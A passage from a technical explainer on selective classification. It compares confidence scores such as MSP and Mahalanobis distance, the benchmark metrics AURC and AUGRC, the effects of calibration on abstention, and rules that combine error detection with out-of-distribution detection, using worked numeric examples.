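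Mahalanobis distance has more than twice the AURC of the MSP on unseen subclasses but does better than the MSP on two of the three sets of new classes. This is probably because the features of a lion can lie far from those of the training images even when the classifier correctly answers "large carnivore", so using a distance-based score can mean rejecting a correct answer. Rejecting images that lie far from the training images is the right decision when they belong to a new class.

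A standard OOD test labels each image by where it came from (the outlier label), so accepting the lion would count as a mistake. Jaeger and colleagues instead label each image by whether the classifier got it wrong (the failure label). The classifier got the lion right, so rejecting it counts as a mistake under their label.

The choice of label can decide the winner even between two perfect detectors. The earlier example of 100 photographs had 80 familiar and right, 5 familiar and wrong, 9 unfamiliar and right, and 6 unfamiliar and wrong. Suppose one score is 1 for every right prediction and 0 for every wrong one, and another is 1 for every familiar photograph and 0 for every unfamiliar one:

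| Score | AUROC with failure labels | AUROC with outlier labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect error detector | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Perfect OOD detector | 0.72 | 1.00 |

In their tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues left out the familiar images that the classifier got wrong. The classifier was therefore right on every remaining familiar image and wrong on every new-class image, so separating right from wrong predictions was the same task as separating familiar from new classes. This is the only kind of test in FD-Shifts where scores designed for OOD detection had an advantage, and even there the advantage was not reliable. When the new classes were animals in camera-trap photographs, Mahalanobis distance had a higher (worse) AURC on the vision transformer, at 360, than the MSP at 267 or its dropout average at 163.

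Traub and colleagues repeated the benchmark with AUGRC in 2024. The top three of the 13 scores changed on five of the six datasets, and the rankings by each measure were stable when the researchers resampled the test images 500 times. On CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers abstention score moved from eighth place to third. The benchmark's main conclusion still held, since no score consistently beat the MSP, although averaging the MSP over dropout runs improved it in most settings.

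This second study used only convolutional networks and did not include Mahalanobis distance, so the comparison on the vision transformer still relies on AURC. Max-Logit shows a similar pattern under AUGRC. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than the MSP without shift (65.6 against 54.6, with AUGRC multiplied by 1,000) but better on new classes from TinyImageNet (195 against 203).

### Does calibration help a system abstain?

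FD-Shifts tests which score ranks errors best. Published results conflict on a separate question, whether calibrating the MSP improves its ranking. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that several calibration methods made errors harder to detect. The methods reduced overconfidence partly by lowering the confidence of correct predictions, so their scores overlapped more with those of wrong predictions. Galil and colleagues (2023) studied 523 ImageNet classifiers and, according to Rabanser and Papernot, found that temperature scaling can improve abstention.

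A small example shows how better calibration can come with worse ranking. Suppose a classifier gets three of four predictions right.

| | Confidence in the right predictions | Confidence in the wrong one | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| After | 0.80, 0.74, 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Afterwards, average confidence equals accuracy, so the expected calibration error (ECE) with a single bin is 0. But two of the three correct predictions now rank below the wrong one. Zhu and colleagues argue that some methods cause this by erasing information about how hard each image is. They also report that calibration and error detection can improve together. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) replies that calibration with suitable techniques can help find errors in certain tasks.

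Rabanser and Papernot explain the disagreement by how each method changes the order of the inputs. They start with an ideal system that accepts all of a classifier's correct predictions before any wrong one. If the classifier is 80% accurate, the ideal system makes no errors up to 80% coverage, and at 90% coverage its accuracy is 0.8/0.9 = 89%. The selective-classification gap is how far the real system's accuracy falls below the ideal at a given coverage. The average of this gap over all coverages equals excess AURC.

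They bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

1. Noise: even the best possible classifier is sometimes wrong, because some inputs are ambiguous.
2. Approximation: the actual classifier is right less often than the best possible one.
3. Ranking: the score accepts some inputs that are less likely to be right than others it rejects.
4. Sampling: a finite test set gives an imprecise estimate.
5. Everything else, mainly imperfect training and shifts in the inputs.

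Suppose the best possible classifier is right on 99% of one half of the images and 61% of the other half, or 80% overall. With a good score, the images accepted at 50% coverage are the first half, so accuracy is 99%, one point short of the ideal 100%. With a random score, the accepted images come from both halves and accuracy is 80%, 20 points short, and the 19-point difference between the two scores is the ranking term.

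The bound can be much larger than the gap. For the random score, noise contributes 20 points and ranking 19, so the bound is 39 points while the gap is only 20. The terms are therefore better read as possible causes of the gap than as exact shares of it. The paper's formula for the approximation term also seems to contain a mistake, since it compares the classifier's chance of being right with the probability of class 1. The bound holds if one replaces the probability of class 1 with the best classifier's chance of being right.

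A correction that preserves the order of the inputs can't change the gap, and Rabanser and Papernot expect any reordering by temperature scaling to have little effect. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives these results for CIFAR-100:

| Network | Measure | MSP | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Average gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
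| | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Average gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Average gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the small network's ECE but barely reduced the gap. The ensemble had the higher ECE of the two but was clearly better at abstaining. Some of this advantage may come from the ensemble's accuracy, because excess AURC doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, reduced the gap a little on all three networks.

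The other terms can matter more than the ranking. Replacing the small network with a ResNet-18 reduced the gap by more than half, far more than any change of score did. Heavy corruption raised the average gap on CIFAR-10 from 0.004 to 0.106. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 language model on multiple-choice questions, the average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest.

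Rabanser and Papernot also suggest a way to check whether the ranking could be better. They train a second network on the classifier's features to predict its errors, and compare its squared error with that of the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, the second network did much better than the MSP, but not better than an ensemble's confidence. Better calibration alone can lower squared error, but it probably doesn't fully explain the improvement over the MSP, because the second network also did much better than the temperature-scaled MSP.

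Some calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives every prediction in a bin the same confidence, so the system has to choose among them at random. Vector and Dirichlet scaling, which adjust the logits of each class separately, can put the inputs in a worse order. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using any of the three for abstention, citing tests in which these methods consistently lowered AUROC.

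The published results are therefore compatible. Calibration methods that change training can improve or worsen the ranking, while temperature scaling usually changes it very little. The risk–coverage curve is the right test for a system that must answer a fixed share of its inputs.

### Rejecting likely errors and unfamiliar inputs together

A system that receives both difficult familiar inputs and inputs from new classes needs to reject both. The ideal score for detecting errors is the probability that the prediction is wrong, while the ideal score for detecting OOD inputs is a density ratio. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan et al., 2023) combines the two scores by assigning a penalty to each kind of mistake: c_in for rejecting a familiar input, c_out for accepting an OOD input, and 1 − c_in − c_out for accepting a wrong prediction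 on a familiar input.

The best rule follows from comparing the two decisions for a single input x. Let p be the highest true class probability, and let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of familiar and OOD inputs. Accepting x contributes (1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − p) × p_in(x) + c_out × p_out(x) to the expected cost, and rejecting it contributes c_in × p_in(x). Dividing both by p_in(x) gives the rule to reject when

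(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

If c_out is 0, this is Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, errors on familiar inputs carry no penalty and the decision depends only on the density ratio. Between these extremes, the rule can reject an input with a high density ratio even when the classifier is very likely to be right.

The four types of photograph from the earlier example show how much the costs matter. Here c_in is 0.1, so the rule rejects any type whose total is above 0.1:

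| Type of photograph | 1 − p | Density ratio | Total for c_out = 0.1 | Total for c_out = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, one object | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| Cat and dog together | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Blurred | 0.05 | 40 | 4.04 | 0.085 |
| Horse | 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

With c_out at 0.1, the system rejects blurred photographs even though the classifier is right on 95% of them, because the c_out penalty applies to every accepted OOD input, even when the prediction is right. This makes sense for new classes, which always lead to errors, but it causes needless rejections under covariate shift. A user who cares only about errors should therefore count only new classes as OOD in this rule.

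*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc et al., 2023) considers three goals. The first penalizes mistakes, the second limits them using true and false positive rates, and the third limits them using precision and recall. For all three, the best score is a weighted sum of the probability of error and the density ratio. A score designed only to detect misclassifications, or only to detect out-of-distribution inputs, is therefore not generally the best for doing both.

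The density ratio is the hard part, because it requires knowledge of the OOD inputs. *SCOD* (2024) learns the rule from familiar data and an unlabelled mixture of familiar and OOD inputs, such as a deployed system might collect. This can work because, if a share π of the mixture is OOD, the ratio of the mixture's density to the familiar density is

(1 − π) + π × p_out(x)/p_in(x)

This rises with the density ratio, so it ranks the inputs in the same order. The OOD inputs don't need labels, but they have to be present in the mixture, so the method can't prepare a system for a class that hasn't appeared yet.

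Xia and Bouganis proposed a simpler combination in 2022, called SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), which needs no OOD data. It starts from the MSP and adjusts it with a second score s that is lower for unfamiliar inputs:

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−b(s − a)))

The constants a and b come from familiar data, usually with a set three standard deviations below the mean of s and b set to 1 divided by the standard deviation. For a familiar input with an average s, the second factor is 1 + exp(−3) = 1.05, so the ranking of familiar inputs stays close to that of the MSP. For an input with s five standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 1 + exp(2) = 8.4. With an MSP of 0.9, that input scores −0.84, lower than the −0.42 of a familiar input with an average s and an MSP of 0.6.

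SIRC multiplies the two parts, whereas the ideal rule adds them. An input with an MSP of exactly 1 therefore gets a score of 0, the highest possible, however unfamiliar it is. Very confident networks could lose some of the benefit, especially if their confidences round to 1. Ray and Srivastava, reviewing earlier work, report that SIRC consistently matched or beat the MSP across OOD datasets and network designs.

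A system can also keep the two scores separate and accept an input only if both pass their thresholds. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluates such systems with DS-AURC, a version of AURC for two scores. In one example, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 receives CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs, with ViM as the OOD score and the MSP as the error score. Many pairs of thresholds give about the same coverage, and DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage.

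DS-AURC is never higher than the AURC of a single score, because one of the threshold pairs always amounts to ignoring the second score. The paper therefore describes it as an optimistic bound. Even a random second score could lower DS-AURC slightly, since some pairs will reject a few extra errors by luck. A fair comparison with SIRC or the MSP would require choosing the thresholds on one set of images and measuring the risk on another.

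### When a calibrated probability is still needed

A threshold on a raw score is enough when the losses are the same for every decision. The user tries different thresholds on labelled data and keeps the one with the lowest total loss. If the losses vary from case to case, so does the best threshold. For example, if asking a doctor has a loss of 1 and a wrong answer has a loss of 5, the system should answer when the probability of being right is above 0.8. If a wrong answer has a loss of 100, the probability should be above 0.99. A calibrated probability works in both cases. With a raw score, the user would have to find a separate threshold for every loss, which amounts to converting the score into a probability.

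Calibration can change the decision even when it leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.95 to predictions that are right 80% of the time, a wrong answer has a loss of 10, and asking has a loss of 1. The threshold is then 0.9, so the system answers, with an expected loss of 2 per answer, twice the loss of asking. After calibration, the confidence is 0.8 and the system asks. AURC and AUGRC could be the same before and after, because both depend only on the order of the inputs.

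Costs can also depend on which mistake the system makes, and then even a calibrated MSP is not enough. Consider two scans with these class probabilities, where answering "healthy" costs 1 if the patient has a benign condition and 100 if the patient has cancer:

| Scan | Healthy | Benign condition | Cancer | Expected cost of answering "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.08 |
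| 2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 8.02 |

If a review costs 5, the system should answer for the first scan and send the second to a doctor, although both have an MSP of 0.90. The choice requires calibrated probabilities for all three classes. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that their analysis assumes every error has the same cost and would need to be extended to cases like this.

Combining a classifier's output with other evidence also requires a probability. Suppose a classifier gives a disease a probability of 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a blood test gives a result that is eight times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. If the two are independent given the patient's true condition, the odds become 8 to 4 and the probability rises to 0.67. If the classifier's probability should have been 0.05, the correct result is 0.30. An energy score of 12.24 can't be used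 in this calculation until it is converted to a probability.

Whether a number shown to a person needs calibration depends on what it describes. Traub and colleagues suggest using selective risk to inform a patient whose prediction the system has accepted. For example, a hospital could say that 5% of accepted predictions are wrong. It can measure this rate for any score without converting the score to a probability, but the rate is an average over everyone above the threshold. A patient just above the threshold probably has a higher risk than 5%, and one far above it a lower risk. To tell each patient their own risk, the hospital needs a probability that it has checked on patients like the ones it treats.
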